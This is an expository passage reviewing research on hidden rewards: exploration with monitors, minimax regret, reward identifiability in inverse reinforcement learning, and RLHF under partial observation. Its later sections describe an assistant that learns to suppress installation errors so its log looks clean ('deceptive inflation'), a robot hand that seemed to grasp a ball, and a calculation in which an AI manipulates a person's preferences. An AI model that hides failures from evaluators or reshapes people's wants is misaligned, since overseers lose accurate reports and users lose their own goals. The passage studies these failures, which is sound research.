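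Monitored MBIE-EB, the algorithm that Kazemipour and colleagues propose, assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has not yet seen. This causes the opposite problem, because if a reward is visible only occasionally, the agent may miss it on a few visits, assume it has the lowest value, and never return.

The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it uses the pessimistic values for unseen rewards and optimistic estimates for everything else. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and pursues an artificial reward for seeing rewards it has never seen before. After n failed attempts, it caps its estimate of the chance that the next one succeeds at 1 − e^(−b/n), for a constant b. With b = 5, this limit is about 39 percent after 10 failures and 0.5 percent after 1,000, so the incentive to keep trying gradually shrinks. In the experiments,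 the permitted number of observe episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so their share kept falling.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value in all but a limited number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this number is

S·A·H / (ε³(1−γ)⁵ρ),

where S and A are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode and γ is the discount factor. The remaining term, ρ, is the smallest probability above zero with which the monitor reveals a reward. If the monitor reveals rewards half as often, the limit doubles. Kazemipour and colleagues derive a lower bound with the same factor 1/ρ for a simpler problem without changing states, so they consider this dependence essentially unavoidable.

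The theorem measures the agent's performance as if a permanently hidden reward had its lowest value, so the agent does not have to learn that reward. Such a reward does not affect ρ, although a reward that appears once in a billion attempts makes the limit enormous.

The bound is too loose to predict actual learning times. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000.

### What the experiments tested

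One of the test environments is a grid where a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, gold bars give 0.1, and a snake gives -10. Some other cells also give -10, but the agent never sees this. A button turns on a monitor that reveals the remaining rewards, with a penalty of 0.2 per round. In a harder version, the monitor reveals a reward only 5 percent of the time when it is on.

Monitored MBIE-EB learned the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, avoiding the hidden cells and going to the treasure, though it learned more slowly in the harder one. The strongest earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never received any data to correct them. When Kazemipour and colleagues told their algorithm in advance how the 5 percent monitor worked, it needed 30 percent fewer steps on average. Monitored MBIE-EB did better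 than Directed-E² in 43 of 48 benchmark environments and about equally well in the other five.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm explores efficiently, but weaker evidence for pessimism itself, because the hidden cells in the grid have the lowest possible reward. The agent would have avoided them even if their reward had been high. Kazemipour and colleagues make this point with another example, in which the agent rules out an action that may lead to a treasure chest. They also note that Directed-E² eventually learns the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses are pessimistic, so its failure on the hidden cells came from its starting assumption.

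### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Pessimism about reward is only one way to be cautious. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One has a known reward of 0.5, and the other has a fixed reward between −1 and 1 that the agent never sees.

An agent that maximizes its worst-case reward assumes that the hidden action earns −1 and always takes the known one. Rustichini's benchmark leads to the same choice, since 0.5 is the most the agent can guarantee.

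An agent that minimizes its worst-case regret also accounts for the reward it would miss by avoiding a good action. Let x be the fraction of rounds in which it takes the hidden action. If that action earns 1, the agent loses 0.5 in each of the other rounds, for an average regret of 0.5(1−x). If it earns −1, the average regret is 1.5x. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/4, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.375 per round. Always taking the known action would give 0.5.

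Both answers depend on the assumed range. The upper limit stays at 1 in this table:

| Lowest value the hidden action could earn | Choice by worst-case reward | Time on the hidden action by worst-case regret | Worst-case regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Known action | 4.5% | 0.477 |
| −1 | Known action | 25% | 0.375 |
| 0 | Known action | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Known action | 83% | 0.083 |
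| 0.6 | Hidden action | 100% | 0 |

The upper limit on the hidden action's reward also matters, but only for regret. If the action could earn anything from −1 to 10, minimizing worst-case regret would mean taking it 86 percent of the time. Maximizing worst-case reward would still mean never taking it, however high the upper limit.

No data can show which row of the table applies, because the agent never sees the hidden reward, and the rewards it sees elsewhere don't constrain this one unless somebody assumes a connection. If one designer picks −10 for the hidden reward to be safe and another picks 0.6 out of optimism, their agents will behave in opposite ways despite having identical experience. A prior doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent's experience can't confirm the prior either. For example, an agent that considers every value between −1 and 1 equally likely expects 0 from the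 hidden action and takes the known one.

If all rewards are hidden, assuming the worst does not help the agent choose a policy. Suppose the agent can see whether it is in state A or state B, and each state has an unknown reward between 0 and 1. In the worst case both rewards are 0, so every policy is minimax-optimal. Rustichini's benchmark led to a coin toss in the lamp game only because the agent knew that exactly one of the two actions would earn a reward.

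### Learning from signals that stand in for the reward

A hidden reward can become learnable if something visible depends on it. Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed one such setting, interaction-grounded learning, in 2021. The agent never receives a reward but gets some response to its actions, and it has to work out what the response means.

For example, a learner might look at pictures of digits and guess which of the ten digits each one shows. After every guess, it hears one of two unfamiliar sounds. If the sound depends only on whether the guess was right, the learner can find a policy that nearly always produces the same sound, but it can't tell whether that policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If it also knows that random guesses are usually wrong, it can guess at random for a while and conclude that the more common sound means "wrong".

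The learner cannot check the first of these assumptions. Suppose the rare sound occurs whenever the learner says "seven", whatever the picture shows. Random guessing would again produce the sound one time in ten. The learner would conclude that "seven" is always the right answer and would say nothing else.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling assume instead that similar situations have similar rewards. Their robot moves around a room with eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it sees these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learns from the visible rewards to predict the hidden ones.

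The robot learned to water the plants properly in both halves of the room. The network's average squared error was almost the same for hidden rewards as for visible ones, with a ratio of 1.004. Yet the problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations don't rule out that plants on the right should be left dry. The network succeeded because the same rule happened to hold on both sides.

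In the next experiment it did not. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put four cacti in the right half, where watering one reduces the reward by 1. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot had never seen the reward for watering one, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The ratio of hidden to visible error rose above two billion, probably mostly because the error on visible rewards was so close to zero. If the robot had checked its predictions against every reward it saw, it would have found almost no error.

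### Caution when the predictions disagree

To reduce such mistakes, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks on the same visible rewards, from different random starts. The networks' predictions should be similar for familiar plants and may differ for new ones. At each planning step, the method draws ten networks and improves the policy's average result under either the one or the five that give the policy the lowest value.

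Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this in a garden with one monitored half, where the robot could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti. The other half also contained unfamiliar plants. With a single network, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. They suggest this type looked like a "super-plant" because its numerical code was the exact opposite of a cactus's. The cautious policies watered it about 80 percent less and watered the ordinary plants somewhat more.

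The method depends on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 made the same mistake about the unfamiliar plants, taking the worst of ten would not help. Caution also does harm when the hidden reward is good, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar plants will let them dry out even if they need water.

### Whether the added assumptions make the problem worth studying

A defender of Kosoy can argue that none of these results solves the original problem. In the lamp game, Rustichini's benchmark leads the agent to toss a coin, which it could have decided to do before the first round. Assuming the worst also requires no learning about the hidden reward. The robot waters the right half of the room correctly because its designers have in effect ruled out the hypothesis that plants there have different needs. Under the remaining hypotheses, the visible rewards carry information about the hidden ones,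 so the reward is no longer unobservable.

This argument seems right for Alice and the monster. The guarantees give her at most a reason to hedge between pasta and rice, and they do not make her any better at pleasing the monster.

The argument is weaker when an agent sees only some rewards. The agent in the grid with the treasure must learn, among other things, how the monitor works and which rewards the monitor can reveal. It must also decide when to give up looking. Kazemipour and colleagues can say how well it will do because their theory includes the hidden rewards in the problem.

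Kosoy's definition of an instrumental reward covers the hidden cells. The agent can see which cell it is in, so the definition allows a reward of either −10 or 10 for that cell. But her regret bound in Theorem 2 requires hypotheses with the same transition rule to have the same reward, so the agent cannot be unsure which of the two is correct. A designer who doesn't know the right value cannot use her theorem. With the method of Kazemipour and colleagues, the designer needs to know only a lower limit on the reward, and the agent's guarantee is as reliable as that limit.

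## Whether another source can reveal what the agent cannot observe

An agent that works for somebody can learn about its reward from that person as well as from its own experiments. Kosoy mentions agents that estimate their reward by asking people questions, which is impractical to do all the time. In the 2019 exchange with Demski, she suggested that an AI could learn even an unobservable reward function from its user.

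### Judging the agent by what its user knows

Kosoy's suggestion relies on a standard she calls subjective learnability, in which the reference agent does not know the true environment but has all of the user's knowledge and makes the best use of it. The user models the world as a POMDP with state-dependent rewards that she cannot see. The AI starts with less knowledge than the user, and Kosoy thought it not difficult to imagine a communication protocol that would give it the missing knowledge.

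Suppose Alice gets a robot cook. In the version of her problem that concerns values, she and the robot both know what each dish does to the monster, but only Alice knows which of the resulting conditions is worth having. She can tell the robot in one sentence. The robot still never observes the monster, but Alice's answer depends on the reward function, so the reward function is no longer unobservable for the robot. The robot's ordinary regret stops growing once she answers.

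In the version about facts, Alice wants the monster to be happy and believes with probability 0.8 that it prefers pasta to rice. Suppose the robot knows that she favours one dish with probability 0.8 but doesn't know which. By her estimate, a dish picked without asking makes the monster happy half the time on average, while the dish she would choose does so 80 percent of the time. If asking is as bad as losing nine happy meals, the average gain of 0.3 happy meals each time makes up for it after 30 meals. After asking, the robot does as well at each meal as an agent with Alice's knowledge. But if the monster prefers rice, the robot fails at every meal.

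Subjective learnability therefore helps when the agent doesn't know what the user values, but not when it doesn't know which action causes an outcome that nobody can detect. Like the effective reward and Rustichini's benchmark, it lowers regret by assuming that the reference agent knows less. In the lamp game, it requires more learning than either of them, because the robot has to find out what Alice wants and believes. The robot also adopts her errors, since it can meet the standard perfectly by copying her estimate of 0.8 even if that estimate is badly wrong.

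The suggestion narrows the disagreement about what to study. If a user knows which states have value, asking her is an experiment that gives evidence about the reward, so lack of evidence is no reason to exclude it. The monster's tastes still cannot be learned, because Alice has no evidence about them to pass on.

The standard also assumes that Alice has settled beliefs and values. Someone who is sure that a happy monster is worth 5 dollars makes the same choices as someone who thinks it equally likely to be worth 10 dollars or nothing. If a helper later found a convincing argument about which figure is right, only the second person would want the helper to act on it. People also change their minds in ways that no Bayesian update explains. To handle this, Kosoy has proposed treating the user after each possible history as a separate player in a game.

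### Inferring a reward from what people do

People cannot always say what they want, so researchers also try to infer it from their actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of using an agent's behaviour in a known environment to find the reward function the agent is maximising.

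Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same behaviour. A constant reward, for instance, fits any behaviour. To choose among them, they picked a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but the data support the rejected functions just as well.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much ambiguity about the reward function different kinds of data leave. It treats a data source as a function f, where f(R) is the unlimited data the source would yield if R were the true reward function. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), in which case no amount of data from that source can distinguish them.

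| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including every action that ties for best | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; any change to steps that can never occur from a starting state |
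| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Any change to steps that are impossible in the environment |

A noisily rational person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A measures how the action's long-run value compares with that of the best action, and β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. The results assume that this model is correct and that the learner knows β.

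### Two reward functions behind the same walk

Potential shaping is the main ambiguity in the table. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose Clara lives in a house with a garden, and in each round she either stays where she is or crosses to the other place. Her discount factor is 0.9. Under the "garden" reward function, she earns 1 for every round she stays in the garden. Giving the garden a potential of 20 and the house a potential of 0 turns this into the "doorway" reward function:

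| Step | Garden reward | Doorway reward |
|---|---|---|
| House to house | 0 | 0 |
| House to garden | 0 | 18 |
| Garden to garden | 1 | −1 |
| Garden to house | 0 | −20 |

The garden function describes a Clara who likes being in the garden, while the doorway function describes one who slightly dislikes being there but enjoys going out and hates coming in. If she starts in the house, going out and staying out has a discounted total of 9 under both functions. The garden function gives nothing at first and then 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 9. The doorway function gives 18 at once and then subtracts the same series, which also leaves 9.

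The totals agree because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only the starting state's potential remains, so shaping lowers the total for every course of events from that state by the same amount. Clara's mistakes do not distinguish the two functions either. With β = 1, both predict that she goes out 71 percent of the time when in the house and stays out 87 percent of the time when in the garden.

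Comparisons can tell the functions apart if some courses of events start in the house and others in the garden, because shaping lowers the totals from the garden by 20 and leaves those from the house alone. (These results assume that the person comparing sees everything that happens, which people who evaluate AI systems often do not.)

Noise can make comparisons more informative. If a person never errs when comparing A, B and C, her choices reveal only how she ranks them, say A first and C last, and not whether she would take B over an even chance of A or C. In the logistic model that Skalse and colleagues use, with β = 1, she picks the better option 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 more and 88 percent of the time if it is worth 2 more, so the size of the difference can be calculated from how often she errs. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the noise having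 exactly that form.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

A robot acting for Clara needs a good policy, and it can get one without knowing which reward function is true. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by also treating the intended use of the reward as a function, g. For a robot that will maximise the learned reward, g(R) is the optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. In a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study meet this condition for computing an optimal policy. Noiseless rankings fail it when actions have uncertain results, as the choice between B and the even chance shows.

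But suppose the robot learns the doorway function from Clara and maximises it with a discount factor of 0.99. Going out gives a reward of 18, but staying out then brings a penalty of 1 per round, which totals 99 after discounting, so the robot stays inside. With the garden function, the same robot would go out. Both functions fit everything Clara did, and the ambiguity became harmful only when the discount factor changed.

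Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy if the transition rule changes and the discount factor does not. The other ambiguity of noisily rational behaviour may not. Suppose Clara can stay at home for a reward of 4 or take a bus that ends up at the beach or the museum with equal probability. She usually takes the bus. The beach may be worth 10 to her and the museum nothing, or the reverse. The bus is worth 5 on average in either case, so both reward functions fit her behaviour. Now the company introduces a bus that always goes to the beach. Taking it is optimal under the first reward function, but staying at home is optimal under the second.

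Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average reward in the new one. The result requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action. It also no longer holds if the data include Clara's reactions after she arrives, because those would show how a day at the beach compares with a day at the museum.

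### Data that shrink the classes

Changes of this kind can also be evidence. Suppose Clara has a sister with the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.99. If the sister spends her days in the garden, the doorway function is wrong.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this idea into a theorem about noisily rational agents. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The agent's choice probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only n(k−1) independent numbers and leave n undetermined, one per state. Clara's behaviour supplies two of the four numbers needed. Cao and colleagues show that the undetermined numbers are the long-run values of the states, and that any choice of them yields a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour.

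An agent's behaviour depends on both what an action earns now and what it makes possible later, and observing a second agent with the same reward function can help separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant if the agents' discount factors or transition rules differ enough to satisfy a condition on a system of linear equations. Clara and her sister satisfy this condition, so their behaviour together would rule out every reward function except the true one and its constant shifts. The calculation assumes that the sisters share a reward function, which nobody can infer from their behaviour. It also becomes sensitive to small errors when the two agents are nearly alike, for example with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91.

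A deadline can help distinguish between reward functions, as a second agent can. Suppose Clara knows that this is the last round and that nothing has any value afterwards. Under the garden function, she then has no reason to prefer going out to staying in, so she goes out half the time. Under the doorway function, going out is still worth 18, so she almost always goes. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a known deadline identifies an unchanging reward function up to a constant, provided that the agent can reach every state and that its possible courses of action differ enough in how long they keep it in each state.

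Other results concern how many environments a learner needs. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses two and three demonstrators who share a reward function, and notes that one degree of freedom always remains. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the agent. The number of environments it needs to identify a reward on d states with precision ε grows only like log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. The reward's scale and zero point remain undetermined, but Amin and Singh do not count this as a failure because neither affects which behaviour is best.

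### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that a person's uncertainty about the facts can make their values easier to infer. The paper studies decisions with two options and a right answer that the person may not know, such as an emergency-room doctor's decision whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

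Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1−c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats patients at 30 percent but not at 20 percent, c lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so she regards a missed heart attack as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as needless treatment. If every patient arrived with a perfect test result, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, and we could not infer anything about c from their decisions.

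To estimate c with precision ε, an observer needs on the order of 1/(pε) decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1 and a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the same precision takes ten times as many decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell's method cannot be applied to Alice, although she also decides under uncertainty, because it assumes that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the right answer. A hospital can learn this from its records of which patients turned out to have had heart attacks, but there is no record of which dish the monster preferred. An observer who sees Alice pay extra for pasta therefore cannot separate the probability she assigns from the value she places on the outcome, which is the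 same problem as state-dependent utility.

### When the person may be irrational in unknown ways

All these results assume we know how a person gets from a reward function to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call this step a planner, a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function (p, R) are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

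Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Suppose Ben buys a lottery ticket every week. All the following pairs predict exactly what he does:

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward but overrates small chances | Having money | He wants to be rich and misjudges the odds |
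| The same planner applied to the reverse of his reward function | Losing money | He wants to be poor and goes about it backwards |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | He wants to act exactly as he does, and succeeds |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he likes least |
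| Ignores the reward function | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing |

The pair in the third row uses the same construction as Kosoy's ball-dropping robot.

More environments do not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what Ben would do in every possible situation. An observer who acts on Ben's behalf can still go badly wrong. For any reward function R, let B and W be the total rewards of the best and worst policies under R. A helper whose policy earns V under R has a regret of B−V if R is right and V−W if −R is right. These add up to B−W, the largest regret any policy can have under R, so at least one of them is at least half of that, as in the lamp example. For the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst, this gives the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

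### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A simplicity prior halves the weight of a planner-reward pair for every extra bit in its program. Compatible pairs make identical predictions, so no later evidence changes their relative odds.

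Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces Ben's policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. The strange pairs in the last three rows are only slightly more complex than the policy. As a made-up example, if the shortest program for everything Ben would do were a million bits long, a hundred more bits might be enough to turn it into a pair that says "he wants to do this". All three are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

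A sensible pair probably needs more bits, because it also has to specify which parts of Ben's behaviour are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would need the strength of each such effect in every situation. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. If these judgements take another thousand bits to write down, the prior favours the strange pairs by a factor of about 2⁹⁰⁰.

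This last step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes. The measure also depends on the programming language, since a language built for the purpose could express the true pair in one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that reasonable languages should express operations such as "take the largest" briefly, but they have no exact definition of "reasonable". They also show that if a planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward function, counting running time as well as program length does not remove the strange pairs.

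The reversed pair in the second row does not depend on the conjecture. It differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs, so the two always have similar complexities. Ten extra bits would still shift the odds between them by a factor of about 1,000, but which pair has the extra bits depends on the language, and the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding whether Ben wants money.

This uncertainty can also give an AI a motive to change people. Suppose Clara's real goals are hard to achieve and give her a total reward of 10 over a thousand rounds. An AI could make her crave something trivial that gives a reward of 1 per round, but this would cut her real total to 5. If the AI assigns a 1 percent probability to her new cravings being what she truly values, it expects 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95 from interfering and 10 from leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann use this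 kind of calculation to argue that an agent may override a person's preferences because of an unlikely hypothesis about them.

### Assumptions about how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree with each other. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

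The usual assumption that people are noisily rational excludes all the strange pairs, but it also causes systematic mistakes to be interpreted as preferences. Suppose a man forgets his umbrella on nine rainy mornings out of ten. With β = 1, the inferred reward for leaving without it is about 2.2 higher than for taking it, as if he preferred to get wet.

Another approach is to infer a person's preferences together with particular biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do this for biases such as hyperbolic discounting, which makes people more impatient about near delays than distant ones. Someone who gives a reward n days away a weight of 1/(1+n) prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), all the earlier work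 on which rewards can be identified from behaviour assumed exponential discounting, so it does not cover such a person.

Assumptions about how people compare clips matter just as much. Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people add up the rewards in each clip. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* rejects this, proposes that people judge how far each clip departs from the best course of action, and proves a result about what such judgements identify. Suppose Clara's true reward is the garden function and a friend compares two clips, one of her going out and one of her staying indoors. Both clips earn 0, but staying in delays the garden by a round, which loses 0.9, so the friend prefers the clip where she goes out. A learner that assumes the friend is adding up rewards will wrongly infer that going through the door is rewarding in itself, an error towards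 the doorway function. A designer could try to make people judge as the learner assumes, for instance by showing them the sums, but she would already need the reward function to calculate them.

Laidlaw and Russell's results also cover some flawed decision-makers. Their doctor may use the best rule from a limited set, for example because she ignores one of the test results. If the observer knows the set, the doctor's decisions still identify c. Under a further smoothness condition, they identify c even when the observer knows only that she uses one of several possible sets. Both results assume that she prefers a right decision to a wrong one, which rules out the reversed pair.

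A learner could also infer the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt promising, in which the model starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accepts that such models can improve but argues that none will ever be free of error. It then matters whether a nearly correct model of behaviour yields a nearly correct reward function. Skalse derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to faulty conclusions. In Clara's case, for example, a mistaken discount factor was enough to keep the robot indoors.

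Examining an agent's internal reasoning might replace some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against an opponent who is betting very confidently, but who can beat her only with two particular cards. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to please her opponent by losing, and infer from his confidence that he will win. Her move is the same in both cases, but she bases it on the cards in the first and on his behaviour in the second, so an observer who could read her reasoning would know which she wants. This works for a computer program with clearly named variables, provided the names are accurate. For a brain, somebody would first have to establish which activity represents the cards.

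Speech has the same problem, because speaking is also behaviour. If Alice says "I want the monster to be happy", her words fit equally well with a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want. Kosoy's communication protocol therefore also needs a normative assumption, that users broadly mean what they say. This is much weaker than assuming that people act rationally, and few would dispute it as a general rule. With this assumption, the robot could learn Alice's goal and her probability of 0.8. But it could not learn what the monster likes even from a perfect model of Alice, because her words and actions depend on her beliefs about the monster and would be the same if those beliefs were false.

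## Whether undetectable rewards arise when people train AI systems

People who judge an AI system's work may know as little about the parts they didn't see as Alice knows about the monster. If the system learns its goals from their judgements, some rewards may stay undetermined. Undetectable rewards may therefore be a practical problem, or evaluators may only need to look more closely.

### Learning from an evaluator who sees everything

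Developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple version, a person picks the better of two records of what the system did. The developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any record, and then train the system to get high scores.

The standard theory assumes that the person sees everything that happened and chooses according to the logistic model that Skalse and colleagues used. Under these assumptions, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward, or return, of every course of events up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

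### An assistant that hides an error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps this model of choice but lets the evaluator see only part of what happened. After an observation o, the evaluator gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s|o) and judges o by the expected return, Σ B(s|o)·G(s). Ordinary RLHF treats this judgement as if it were about what really happened.

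The main example is a toy problem in which an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only a log. The assistant can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages. The log is blank both when the assistant skips CUDA and when the installation fails with error messages suppressed.

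The rewards below are illustrative. Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure.

| Outcome | True reward | Log | Reward the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 4 | Success message | 4 |
| Visible failure | −2 | Error message | −2 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | Blank | −1 |
| CUDA skipped | 0 | Blank | −1 |

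A normal installation earns an average reward of 1, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. Suppressing errors earns −0.5, but the evaluator estimates 1.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to suppress them. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 40 percent likely, a blank log would look worse than an error message, and the assistant would install CUDA normally.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a truly optimal policy, it appears to earn a higher return and the evaluator overestimates its return by more on average. In the example, the average overestimate is 0 for the normal installation and 2 for the one with suppressed errors. The definition does not depend on what the assistant intends.

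Overjustification, the opposite failure, happens when the evaluator is too suspicious. In a second toy problem, a successful installation normally leaves the log blank, and a sceptical evaluator who sees a blank log assumes that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant learns to produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the entire weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Formally, the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but earns less true reward than the optimal policy.

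Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if one policy is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal, and another is truly optimal but not optimal according to RLHF, then the first must show at least one of two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification, relative to the second.

The score that RLHF learns resembles Kosoy's effective reward, since both replace a hidden reward with its expected value. Using the effective reward never changed which policy was best, because the agent calculated it with knowledge of its own policy, but the evaluator here doesn't know whether the assistant habitually suppresses errors. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy and how the environment works would judge the policy correctly on average, even without seeing anything the assistant did.

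### What remains undetermined when the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs

A learner could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues suppose that it knows B exactly and receives unlimited comparisons. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function fits all the feedback exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, c is a constant, and G′ meets two conditions. Its expected value under the evaluator's beliefs must be zero after every observation, and it must be possible to write it as a sum of rewards for individual states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

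In the first installation problem, the ambiguity is larger. A success message looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees this message thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant suppressed errors. The true reward is 4 for both kinds of success, but a reward of 12 for success with errors suppressed and 2 for normal success also averages 4. No comparison of logs can distinguish these two reward functions. Under the alternative function, suppressing errors is worth 3.5 on average and a normal installation is worth 0, so a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could still adopt the wrong policy.

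Differences in the evaluator's beliefs can remove an ambiguity. Suppose a blank log follows a warning about disk space in some records but not in others, and the warning itself does not affect reward. The evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80 percent with the warning and 20 percent without it. If she values the blank log at −4 with the warning and −1 without it, the only rewards that fit are −5 for a hidden failure and 0 for skipping.

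Lang and colleagues find no remaining ambiguity in the problem with the detailed log. The evaluator would not notice one particular change to the returns, but that change cannot be written as a sum of rewards for states. The result therefore depends on the assumption that a state has the same reward wherever it occurs.

Lang and colleagues also tested the correction in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the corrected version found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attribute the success to luck. In another of their examples, a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

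When no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs (B) causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This matters because nobody would know B exactly. For a realistic system, B would be a table of probabilities over every possible course of events, and people do not form such detailed beliefs.

### Modelling what evaluators think they saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more manageable description in which a person thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, and gives each feature a weight. The true return is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The person's feedback uses the same weights but multiplies each by how strongly its feature seems to be present.

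In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought they saw a grasp. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

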